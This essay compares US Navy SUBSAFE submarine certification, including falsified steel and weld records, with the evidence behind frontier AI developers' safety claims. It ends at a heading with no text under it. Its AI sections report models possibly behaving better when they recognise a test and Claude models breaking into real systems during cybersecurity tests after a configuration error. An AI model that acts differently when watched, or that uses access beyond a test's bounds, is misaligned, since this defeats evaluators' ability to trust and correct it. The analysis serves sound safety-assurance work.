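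Peter Wilkinson helped develop safety-case regulation for the North Sea after the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, and later for Australia. In his review of Leveson's paper, also titled *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, he accepted that confirmation bias is a real danger. He argued that the remedy is a capable regulator who challenges each case rigorously, a role he thought Leveson had paid too little attention to. He also thought she had relied too heavily on the Nimrod, whose safety case came from a seriously flawed system. His reply is fair for countries that pay for enough good inspectors, but it doesn't help much where one inspector covers 58 installations. The Nimrod also had an independent adviser, who did not prevent its loss.

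Wilkinson's objection to the comparison with submarines is stronger. One organization runs the American fleet, which has only a few classes of boat, so it can write detailed rules that fit them all. Offshore platforms vary widely in design and belong to many companies. He also pointed out that prescriptive rules don't remove the need to prove safety, because they imply that anyone who follows them will be safe.

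He also disputed Leveson's statement that offshore oil had much higher accident rates under safety cases, saying that she gave no source and that North Sea data did not support it. The data he cited start in the late 1990s, several years after the new system began, so they can't show whether it improved safety. A review of earlier research, which Wilkinson quoted, found good support for the view that the rules had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before.

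Habli, Alexander and Hawkins concede more in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, although they work at the University of York, where researchers developed much of the modern method. They reject some criticisms as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. But they consider the worry about confirmation bias credible and call the evidence for the value of safety cases weak, though no weaker than the evidence for most other safety activities. They think the useful question is whether safety cases do better than the alternatives, and in what circumstances.

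They think, for example, that a more rigorous argument would add little for the braking software of an ordinary piloted airliner, but might prevent accidents with software that taxis an aircraft without a pilot. Nobody has tested this, but if they are right, compliance should work best for familiar designs, whose dangers have had decades to emerge, and argument should matter more for new ones.

SUBSAFE has some protection against confirmation bias because the list of required records exists before anyone looks at the boat. If the record of a pressure test is missing, even a reviewer who badly wants the boat to pass will see that it is missing. The people who write the list don't have this protection, but the remedy Bloomfield and Rushby propose for arguments could help them too. It requires developers to search for reasons their case might be wrong, and to record each doubt and how they resolved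 it.

### Justifying the standard first

James and colleagues propose a way to combine the two approaches for submarines. In their system, a navy starts with safety goals and chooses standards to meet them. It must then justify those standards for the particular boat before independent reviewers check the design against them and surveyors check the finished product.

The example is a hull valve whose failure could sink the boat. A builder might choose an established commercial code for pressure vessels, but such codes don't account for the motion of a vessel at sea or the shock of an underwater explosion, so a valve could comply fully and still fail in battle. Having to justify the choice of code should expose this gap before the valve is built. The builder then adds the missing requirements, and after that the work is much like SUBSAFE, with material certificates, witnessed tests and records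 kept for the life of the boat.

The extra step still relies on experts to decide whether a standard suits the boat, how critical each component is and whether to accept a part that falls short. James and colleagues would put a flexible section of seawater pipe in the highest risk category partly because nobody has experience with one in a submarine. They offer a worked example but no accident data, and Lloyd's Register sells the service. Still, a navy that followed their procedure would at least have to ask whether its requirements were the right ones.

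### What the records replace

Sandom concludes that safety assurance is ultimately a matter of professional judgment, and this is true of SUBSAFE too. The program mostly changes when people exercise that judgment and whether they must record it. It replaces unrecorded judgment at the point of release, such as the Portsmouth managers' confidence in the Thresher's untested joints.

An engineer in the technical authority or the safety office who is uneasy about a boat can still speak up and delay it, even if its paperwork is perfect.

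## Has evidence-based certification worked, and how has it failed?

The Navy has never lost a submarine that it had certified under SUBSAFE. Sullivan told Congress that it lost sixteen submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, an average of one every three years. People who praise the program usually cite these two facts, and both are correct, but the earlier losses include many accidents that no pipe inspection would have prevented.

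### How many submarines should have sunk?

The formula for the chance of a test without failures, *e*^(−*m*), also gives the chance of a period without losses. Here *m* is the expected number of losses, and it depends on which earlier losses are used to estimate the loss rate.

| Losses used to set the rate | Rate | Expected losses in the 63 years since 1963 | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 non-combat losses, 1915–1963 | One in 3 years | 21 | Less than one in a billion |
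| The three losses of 1946–1963 | One in 6 years | 10.5 | About 1 in 36,000 |
| The Thresher alone | One in 18 years | 3.5 | 3 percent |

The first row clearly shows that submarines became safer, but it is weak evidence of why. *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents* (Cox, 2018), a list by the director of the Navy's history office, includes five boats that sank after collisions and five that ran aground between 1915 and 1963. SUBSAFE does not prevent a surface ship from hitting a submarine. Cox also warns that the total depends on what counts as a loss, since some boats sank in port and others returned to service after salvage.

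The three losses after the Second World War had little in common. The Cochino sank in 1949 after a fire and two battery explosions. The Stickleback lost power in the late 1950s, came up just ahead of a destroyer escort, and flooded after the two collided. Only the Thresher's loss was blamed on a piping failure, and that explanation is disputed.

That leaves one relevant accident in 18 years. At that rate, the chance of no such accident in the next 63 years would be about 3 percent. This is weaker evidence for SUBSAFE than it appears, because the rate is based on one accident and the period ends in 1963 only because the accident happened then. A calculation that doesn't depend on the rate gives a higher chance. If SUBSAFE had no effect, the risk stayed constant from 1946 to 2026, and exactly one such accident occurred in those 81 years, the chance that it fell in the first 18 would be 18/81,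 or 22 percent.

Calendar years are also a crude measure of exposure, because the risk comes from diving. The fleet is smaller than it was in the 1950s, and some older boats went uncertified for years after 1963. If certified boats had half the exposure of the earlier fleet, the last row would give 1.75 expected losses and a 17 percent chance of none. But modern submarines dive deeper and spend much more of their time underwater, which should raise the expected losses.

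### Other reasons for the record

By 1963 the Navy was already replacing its diesel-electric submarines with nuclear ones. Nuclear submarines seldom need to surface, so they spend less time where ships could hit them. They also depend much less on large batteries like those that exploded on several boats in Cox's list. Navigation and sonar improved too. Sullivan testified that the Navy also restricted the depth of every submarine as soon as the Thresher sank, until it better understood what had happened.

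SUBSAFE both improved the submarines and raised the standard of proof for work done on them. One improvement gave crews a faster way to close seawater valves, which makes a boat safer even if its records are poor. Because the Navy introduced both kinds of change together, the loss record can't show how much of the improvement in safety came from requiring objective evidence.

Cox lists five Soviet and Russian nuclear submarines that sank at sea between 1970 and 2000, which suggests that newer technology alone was not enough to prevent sinkings. But four of them sank after a fire or an explosion, which SUBSAFE does not cover. The fifth, the K-429, sank on a test dive in 1983.

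American submarines have also had serious fires. One killed three of the Bonefish's crew in 1988, and a shipyard worker set fire to the Miami during an overhaul in 2012. The Navy retired both boats because the damage was too expensive to repair. Leaving out these fires is reasonable when judging a program about flooding, but not when judging how safe submarines are overall.

### The Scorpion, the San Francisco and the Titan

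The Scorpion is the only submarine the Navy has lost at sea since 1963. It sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard, after the Navy had deferred its SUBSAFE inspections. A court of inquiry ranked a torpedo accident first among the possible causes, but neither the court nor a second group, which had photographs of the wreck, reached a firm conclusion. Cox mentions theories ranging from a defective trash compactor to a Soviet attack, and puts the likelihood of an attack at about zero.

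Sullivan told Congress that the evidence pointed to a cause of the Scorpion's loss that SUBSAFE would not have addressed. The Naval Sea Systems Command later said the cause was unknown. If so, certification might have made a difference. Because the Scorpion was not certified, its loss doesn't count against SUBSAFE, but it is also weak evidence for the program.

The San Francisco is a better example. On 8 January 2005 it ran into an undersea mountain south of Guam at high speed. The impact killed one man, injured 25 and wrecked the bow, but the boat managed to surface, and the Navy later repaired it with major components from a retired submarine. According to The Day's *Every day, we work to make sure that it does not happen again* (2013), two officials called SUBSAFE critical to its safe return. This is plausible, because the crew's survival depended on a watertight hull and a way to get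 back to the surface, which are what SUBSAFE certifies. Still, there is no comparable collision involving an uncertified submarine, and a hull is equally strong with or without its records, so this case can't show how much the certification itself contributed.

The Titan, a small submersible that took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, imploded in June 2023, killing all five people aboard. It had never been approved by a classification society, an independent body that inspects and approves ships. The U.S. Coast Guard announced the results of the official inquiry in *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025). The main findings, as summarized in Sea Technology's *USCG Report*, were that the operator, OceanGate, had inadequate processes for design, certification, maintenance and inspection.

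The Jerusalem Post reported that OceanGate repeatedly took the Titan to about 3,800 meters with a window rated for 650 meters. A certifier could have objected based on the window's paperwork alone. However, the window was probably not the part that failed. According to gCaptain, investigators suspected either a glued joint at the front of the craft or the carbon-fiber hull near it. PortNews reported that OceanGate did not investigate structural anomalies from earlier dives. A Navy yard that noticed something similar in a submarine's hull would have had to tell headquarters within a day.

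OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush, designed the Titan and was piloting it when it imploded. Michigan Public (2025) reported that he had ignored safety warnings. Since he dived in the craft himself, his confidence was probably sincere, like that of the yard workers who sailed on the Thresher. The Titan is a good example of what certification is meant to prevent, but it is weaker evidence of how well certification works, because a company willing to accept outside inspectors would probably have built a different submersible.

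### Decades of false steel tests

Bradken's foundry in Tacoma, Washington, became the Navy's leading supplier of the high-yield steel castings that shipbuilders use to make submarine hulls. According to the Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022), the foundry's director of metallurgy, Elaine Thomas, falsified strength and toughness results for more than 240 batches of steel over 32 years. The false results covered about half of the castings the foundry produced for the Navy, and those castings were meant for 30 submarines.

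Toughness is a metal's resistance to cracking, for instance when a submarine hits something. According to HeraldNet's report on the criminal complaint, many of the false results were for toughness tests at minus 100 degrees Fahrenheit. Thomas told an investigator that she might have altered the results because she thought this was "a stupid requirement". Seawater never gets nearly that cold, but a very cold test can be a convenient substitute for a violent one, because steel becomes more brittle both in the cold and under a sudden blow.

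Even if Thomas was right about the temperature, she should have asked the Navy to change the requirement or approve an exception. Instead, she relied on her own engineering judgment and forged the evidence that would have shown that she had done so. The judge called it "a crime of pride and ego" and sentenced her to 30 months in prison.

The fraud came to light in May 2017, when a laboratory employee noticed altered test cards. HeraldNet reports that the employee was a metallurgist whom the company was preparing to take over Thomas's job. The government contends in the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* with Bradken that the company's internal controls had missed the false results. Bradken told the Navy about the discrepancies but then suggested that they were not fraud. The company admitted that this had hindered the Navy's investigation, according to the Department of Justice's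 *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020).

By then the steel was inside submarines. By February 2022 the Navy had spent nearly $14 million assessing the parts and the risk, including 50,000 hours of engineering work. It chose to monitor some of the substandard castings in service, so engineers had to judge whether steel that had failed its tests was good enough. The Department of Energy (2022) told its sites to look for Bradken parts.

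None of the affected submarines has sunk. The toughness requirement may have had a generous margin, or perhaps none of the boats has yet had the kind of collision the requirement was meant to protect against.

Comparing documents would not have exposed Thomas, because each casting had a test record that showed a pass. The Naval Sea Systems Command describes material records that go back as far as the quarry, but tracing material to its source does not reveal a false test result. Retests by a second laboratory could have caught the fraud quickly. If half the batches would have failed a retest and the Navy had picked five at random, the chance of all five passing would have been 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. Even if only one batch in five would have failed, 14 retests would have had about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one failure.

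### Welds at Newport News

Newport News Shipbuilding in Virginia, one of the two companies that build the Navy's submarines, has had several known weld problems since 2007. The first seems to have been an honest mistake. McCabe (2009) reported in The Virginian-Pilot that the yard had allowed welders to carry two types of filler metal. Some mistakenly used a copper alloy on corrosion-resistant steel pipes, which can make the joints leak and crack. A welder who picked up the wrong rod could have signed the form in good faith.

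Fein reported in *Navy Report* that a long Navy investigation found such joints were probably rare and unlikely to fail, and that a bad one would leak before it broke, giving the crew time to react. Fein also reported that, before reaching this conclusion, the Navy had kept the first three Virginia-class submarines in port and widened the inquiry to other submarines and to aircraft carriers.

In May 2009, a weld inspector told a supervisor that a colleague, Robert Ruks, was initialing welds without inspecting them, according to *Northrop Grumman Inspector's Lies Raise Alarms* (Cavas, 2009). Ruks admitted to falsely certifying three welds on a submarine. *Former Shipyard Worker Pleads Guilty to Making False Statements* (Department of Justice, 2011) reports that he then lied to investigators about how many other vessels he had failed to inspect. Cavas put the number of doubtful joints at more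 than 10,000, and UPI (2009) reported that the Navy was rechecking work on 13 ships.

The yard used its computer records of every weld to find the ones Ruks had handled. Defense Industry Daily reported that about a tenth of those on submarines were SUBSAFE joints. Reinspecting them all took 18,906 hours and cost about $654,000. The Maritime Executive (2011) counted 16 defective welds, two of them in pipes, and the Department of Justice said one of the pipe welds was critical to SUBSAFE. Ruks went to prison for 37 months.

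So roughly one weld in 600 was defective. Random retesting would have worked well at Bradken, but it would have been nearly useless here, because auditors would have had to retest almost 1,900 welds for a 95 percent chance of finding a defective one. Ruks's signatures, though false, were far more useful because the yard could use them to identify which 10,000 welds to inspect again.

Physical evidence can also expose false inspections. In June 2016 the yard received information that another inspector, Joseph Powell, had certified a weld without following the inspection procedure. According to the Department of Justice's *Former NNS Inspector Plead Guilty to Falsely Certifying Welds*, the yard found that some of the welds he had certified had no inspector's markings and no residue of the test powder, and that some needed repair. Powell accepted, for sentencing, that his false certifications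 from about December 2015 to June 2016 had cost the government $43,500. The Department of Justice did not give the total number of welds.

In the most recent case, Boykin, the yard's president, told workers in a September 2024 message, *Serious and Disappointing News to Share*, that some welders had knowingly violated procedures on submarines and aircraft carriers. Workers had reported themselves or called a company hotline. Stars and Stripes (2024) reported that the faulty welds affected 26 ships, three of them already in service.

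By December, investigators had traced the problem to about two dozen of the yard's 1,700 welders, Fabey reported in *Shipbuilders, US Navy to assess amount of rework needed*. These welders had skipped or shortened preheating, which means heating the surrounding metal before starting a weld. Without preheating, some steels cool too fast after welding and become hard and prone to cracking. An inspector can look for cracks later but can't measure how warm the metal was before the welder began.

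Two of the ships in service were submarines. The newer one, the New Jersey, had joined the fleet ten days before the Navy secretary, Carlos Del Toro, learned of the problem. According to Air Force Times, Del Toro told Congress that NAVSEA had found no faulty welds on parts that affected the three ships' safety and had judged the ships safe to operate. The Navy sent its own experts to the yard, and the Department of Justice began an investigation. By December the Navy and the yard had a method for assessing the welds but had not determined how many needed repair.

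### What a signature cannot prove

A signature doesn't prove that an inspector looked at the weld, that the number on the card came from the laboratory's machine, or that a welder heated the metal before welding it. If the signer is lying, someone has to find out another way.

Coworkers usually exposed the problems in these cases. Thomas's intended successor noticed the altered cards, a fellow inspector reported Ruks, and shipyard workers revealed the missing preheating. No public account credits a SUBSAFE audit with finding any of these problems. The audits may still have deterred other people from cheating or caught small lapses that never reached a court. But Thomas's fraud continued through roughly three decades of Navy audits of organizations that did SUBSAFE work.

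In 2013 an official quoted in The Day worried that people would grow complacent after so long without a loss, and that new suppliers had to learn the program's standards. By then the metallurgist at Bradken's foundry, a longtime supplier, was in her third decade of falsifying tests.

Better recordkeeping can make some kinds of falsification harder. Under its agreement with prosecutors, Bradken created new positions to oversee laboratory tests and installed an information system with anti-fraud controls. A system that copies readings straight from the testing machine would stop someone from changing a number afterward, but someone could still test a piece of better steel and record it under the wrong batch. The Navy would therefore still need an independent person to choose the sample and watch the test.

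Once investigators had a reason to be suspicious, they also used the old records to work out the extent of Thomas's fraud, comparing the results she had certified with the company's internal records.

### What SUBSAFE costs

Nobody seems to have published a total cost for SUBSAFE. The Navy pays for much of it through construction and repair contracts, where it is hard to separate the cost of documenting a weld from the cost of making it.

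The Ruks case allows a rough estimate of what weld inspection costs. Reinspecting about 10,000 joints cost $654,000, or about $65 per joint, and took just under two hours per joint. A Virginia-class submarine has up to 300,000 welds, according to Defense Industry Daily. If a tenth of them were SUBSAFE joints, inspecting each one once at that price would cost about $2 million, which is very little for a submarine that costs billions. The estimate leaves out material records, audits, repairs to rejected work and the time a boat spends waiting for them, which together probably cost much more.

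False evidence adds to the cost. By 2022 the Navy had spent nearly $14 million dealing with Bradken's steel, more than the $10.9 million the company paid to settle the government's claims. Only half of that settlement was restitution.

The benefit is just as uncertain, because nobody knows how many losses SUBSAFE has prevented. If it has prevented one loss in 63 years, and a replacement submarine costs $4 billion, the saving on the boat alone is about $63 million a year. That leaves out the lives of the crew, and the Thresher and the Scorpion each lost about a hundred people or more. In 2013, when Congress was cutting the defense budget, one of the officials cited in The Day said that SUBSAFE's funding was not at risk.

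## What evidence supports safety claims about frontier AI models today?

NAVSEA writes the requirements a shipyard has to meet and decides whether the shipyard has met them. Developers of frontier AI models mostly write their own requirements, test their own models and publish an account of the results.

### What developers publish

A developer first writes a safety framework, listing capabilities that could do severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and setting a threshold for each. The framework also commits the developer to adding protections if a model crosses a threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions for halting a model's development.

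Most of these thresholds are described in words. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Somebody has to judge whether the help is meaningful, whereas an inspector could measure whether a brazed joint met the Navy's standard. xAI and Magic rely more on numerical test scores, which are easier to check but may not track the danger as well.

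When a developer releases a model, it publishes a system card, a report on how it tested the model and what it found. Developers revise these cards after release. Two days after releasing Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic corrected the model's name on figures in three sections of its *System Card* (2026). On September 22, OpenAI (2026) noted in the GPT-6 Astra card that it had changed some of its evaluations and added results from the new versions. Both companies date their changes, so readers can tell which edition of a card someone relied on.

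Some developers also publish risk reports arguing that the overall danger from their models is acceptable. Anthropic released a pilot in October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low, but not negligible, risk that the company's models would act against its intentions and contribute to a catastrophe. They published the report with two reviews, one by colleagues and one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic now issues such reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The 186-page August 2026 report disclosed an unreleased model.

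The evidence a developer needs changes once a model crosses a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore has to show that its protections work, because it can no longer argue that the model is incapable of harm. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model sold under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. Tests of the model alone would not show whether either product is safe.

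### The claims for one release

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22. The main safety claims in the card's summary rest on quite different kinds of support.

| Claim about Opus 5.5 | Support | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It is about as good at AI research as Mythos 5.1, or slightly better | Anthropic's tests, plus five tasks that METR ran | Partly a checkable record |
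| It matches or beats two earlier models on every cybersecurity test reported | Test scores | Summary of results |
| It gives harmless answers slightly less often than Opus 5 | Test scores | Summary of results |
| AI has not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of Anthropic's development | Internal measurements | Summary of results, plus judgment |
| It lacks the capabilities that Anthropic associates with making novel biological or chemical weapons | Test results and known weaknesses | Judgment based on a summary |
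| The risk of catastrophe from misalignment is low | The argument in the August risk report | Staff judgment |

The first claim has the best support because an outside organization tested the model. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days. One of its tasks was a version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another researcher with the same access could repeat it. But METR let Anthropic review and edit its draft summary before METR approved the final text. METR also said its work was "not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". Anthropic's statement that outside testing was consistent with its own conclusion is therefore weaker support than it may sound.

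An outside evaluation may also depend heavily on what the developer provides. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied primarily on information from Anthropic and background knowledge of earlier models, and used its own tests as a supplement. Anthropic's information included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Captain Hamby similarly relied on the yard's report about the Thresher's pipes in 1963. METR at least states which evidence came from the company, so readers can give it less weight.

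The test scores include some unflattering results. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent, without the safeguards it adds in its products, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A company that wanted only to reassure its customers might have left this out. But a percentage summarizes many individual answers, and an outsider would need the prompts, the answers and the grading rule to check it.

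### Close to a threshold

The claim about the pace of development is hard to verify even with good measurements, because someone has to estimate how fast the work would have gone without AI. In November METR published a separate study of AI research at Anthropic, for which it says it had much more internal information (METR, 2026). METR estimated that AI was speeding up this research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have concluded that Mythos 5.2, which it released that month, had crossed the company's threshold for automated research.

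An estimate of 1.9 can't establish that a developer is under a limit of 2 if the true figure could be 3. A shipyard can allow for uncertain ultrasound readings by setting a stricter pass mark, and a developer could likewise commit to adding protections once its estimate reaches, say, 1.5. It would sometimes add them before they were needed, but it would be less likely to add them too late.

For biological weapons, the measurements are detailed but the pass mark is unclear. Anthropic gave people 16 hours to complete research tasks with Mythos 5.2's help, including one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Of the 16 participants in that task, 13 said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. However, no report scored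 above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model often misjudged which ideas were new.

Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that these results do not put the model over the threshold for novel weapons, but objects that nobody outside the company knows what result would have. He calls such decisions "a function of vibes", which is a little harsh, since the staff had a good deal of evidence to consider. But if graders had estimated 30 working days, careful readers could have disagreed about whether the model was over the threshold.

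### The argument that misalignment risk is low

A model is misaligned if it pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight numbered claims to support its rating of this risk. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Another is that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic bases this claim on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, the training it actually used, and its tests of the finished models.

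This is much like a safety case. Because the claims are numbered, a critic can dispute one without arguing about the rest, and can see which ones depend on judgment. For example, no test record can prove the seventh claim, that Anthropic has considered the right dangers.

The four grounds for the claim about unnoticed misalignment may also share a weakness. Suppose each would wrongly reassure Anthropic one time in five. If their errors were independent, all four would be wrong together only one time in 625. But if the same problem could undermine all four, such as a model behaving well because it recognizes a test, they could all be wrong together as often as one time in five. Anthropic lists test recognition among the report's limitations, and cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company found signs of it affecting Mythos 5.2's choices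 in 43 percent of its automated audit transcripts.

Outside reviewers have already found fault with an earlier report, a kind of scrutiny that the Nimrod's safety case received only after 14 people had died. In February, Anthropic argued that there was little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any of its less capable models, causing a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed people about their use of the model, but METR thought the results provided little evidence because of the sample size, the survey's wording and people's difficulty in judging such things accurately. The conclusion may still have been right. METR (2026) published its original and updated reviews in May and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

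The ratings can change without any change in the models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary for cybersecurity readers, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also revised its past assessment of known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests. Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap when it made the earlier assessment, which presumably assumed that the classifiers were working. The commentary adds that Anthropic had become less confident about its rating for automated research because its models had reached the top of its best tests. Once models reach the top of a test, it can't measure further gains in capability.

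### The records behind the summaries

Developers have far more evidence than they publish. The computer running a test of an AI model can save a transcript of everything the model wrote and did. Anthropic used its stored transcripts to investigate incidents in which Claude broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. Any record based only on the test's description would have been false, even though nobody had lied.

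Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). That search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August while collecting material to share with METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

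The Newport News yard had used its weld records similarly, to find every joint Robert Ruks had signed for. In both cases, investigators could use old records to examine a question nobody had thought of when the work was done. But the wider search relied on Claude to judge the conduct of Claude models, and a reader of the July announcement could not have known that a set of transcripts was missing. Anthropic found the gap partly because an outsider was about to look at the evidence.

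### Safety cases for AI and their critics

In 2024 two papers proposed that AI developers write safety cases. Clymer and colleagues described four kinds of argument a developer might make: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it can be trusted not to cause one even though it could, or that credible AI advisers consider it safe. Later that year Buhl and colleagues discussed how companies and governments could use safety cases, but acknowledged that it was still unclear what one for frontier AI would look like.

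Both papers cited the use of safety cases in older industries as a reason to adopt them for AI. Anthropic and Google DeepMind soon included safety cases in their frameworks, and researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute wrote templates, including one for arguing that a model cannot carry out dangerous cyberattacks.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think that this work uses the term "safety case" but leaves out much of the method. They mainly criticize its focus on the moment of release. A developer finishes a model, tests it, finds nothing dangerous and concludes that it is safe to deploy. Aircraft engine makers fire birds into their engines, they note, but that test is only one part of an argument that begins with the design. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and the fact that it didn't crash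 during testing would not be enough to show that it is safe.

They want an AI developer to begin by identifying hazards, then record how it tried to remove or reduce each one before, during and after training. For example, a model could help someone make a chemical weapon. The developer would first check what the training data contain about chemistry. It probably couldn't remove all the relevant material, so it would train the model to refuse dangerous requests, then add safeguards because that training is imperfect. Some risk would remain, and a named person would have to decide whether to accept it. This decision is similar to approving a departure from specification on a submarine, except that the submarine decision belongs to an engineer who is independent of the schedule.

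Feakins and colleagues also find gaps in the arguments themselves. One template supports the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack with test results, but doesn't explain why those results are sufficient. They also question how researchers decide which harms count. Clymer and colleagues focus on catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Giving a model the wrong goal is a recognized hazard, but it is unclear whether a developer would have to address it before it could cause harm on that scale.

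The criticism fits the 2024 papers better than the latest risk reports. In August, Anthropic made a separate claim about the training processes behind its models, and that claim covered the models' use inside the company as well as after release. An engine's design is also more informative than a model's. An engineer can calculate the stress on a fan blade from its drawing, but nobody can calculate a model's behavior from its training data. A developer that follows this advice will have better records of its decisions but will still depend heavily on tests of the finished model.

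Other critics object to safety cases altogether, because the developer sets out to confirm that its system is safe. Leveson made the same point about older industries. Bowen and colleagues wrote that under British military standards, evaluators "only need to confirm a single compelling safety case", after which testing can stop. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, worries about how safety cases affect people's thinking and would prefer developers to just collect evidence.

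Feakins and colleagues reply that Bowen and colleagues have misread the standards, since Britain's Ministry of Defence expects people to keep reassessing equipment until it leaves service. They answer Greenblatt that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and that the complaint applies to confirmatory paperwork, which safety engineers also condemn. This deals with the charge that a safety case ends the testing but not the charge of bias, because a company that starts its safety case two years earlier still wants to release the model. Feakins and colleagues give an example of a better argument, which lists controls for each stage of a model's life, but no evidence that developers who write one make safer decisions.

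### Differences between companies

Anthropic publishes more than most developers, so its documents are not typical. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence from before June 3. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had seven outside experts assign the grades. Three of the six areas they graded concern the documents and tests described here.

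| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | B− |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | F | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | F | D− | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D− |

The institute urged the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and France's Mistral, to publish a full safety framework. Outsiders can't check whether a company followed rules it never published. xAI has a framework with thresholds, but the institute found no procedure linking them to the decision to release a model. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to their limits. SUBSAFE's requirements have also changed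 over the years, but a shipyard could not rewrite a requirement it was about to miss.

These grades are better evidence of what companies disclose than of how safe their models are. The institute could not verify the companies' claims and had to assume that their official reports were true. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. A company that tested carefully but published little would get a poor grade, and the graders could not tell it from one that had barely tested.

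### What the law makes developers write down

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They must also give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model explaining why they consider its risks acceptable, which amounts to a short safety case. They must keep previous versions of a model's documentation until ten years after the model went on the market.

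California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, so a developer that breaks its own rules may also break the law. When it releases a new model, the developer must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must keep the unredacted information for five years. This retention rule does not require it to keep every transcript behind a test score, whereas the Navy keeps the form for each pressure test.

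SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A prosecutor could probably prove that a developer invented a test result, but it would be much harder to prove that a rating of "low" was unreasonable if the developer's staff sincerely believed it.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep the records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. This version came closer than California's law to requiring objective quality evidence, because it covered the tests as well as the conclusions. The governor signed the act that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that made it more like California's law. It is due to take effect on January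 1, 2027.

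## What would an auditable evidence file for an AI model contain?

California's law requires developers to keep some records but does not define a complete set. Published reports give little guidance either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, notes that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test.

The illustrative file below supports one narrow claim about an imaginary chat service. All its entries are invented.

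| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | When people ask for help making any of 40 listed chemical weapons, the public chat service gives usable help less than once in 200 requests |
| Boundary | Model weights, system prompt, two filters and a web search tool, each with its hash |
| Pass mark | At most 5 harmful answers found in 3,000, fixed a week before the test |
| Test | Version 7 of the request set, the settings, and all 3,000 transcripts |
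| Grader | An AI model that caught 80 of 100 planted harmful answers |
| Result | 3 harmful answers found |
| Signatures | Four named people, each for one part of the work |
| Second run | An outside laboratory sent 600 new requests and found 1 harmful answer |
| Exceptions | One filter works poorly in Welsh; a named engineer accepted this until March |
| Void if | Anything inside the boundary changes, or someone finds a way around the filters |
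| Expiry | Three months after the test |

### What the claim covers

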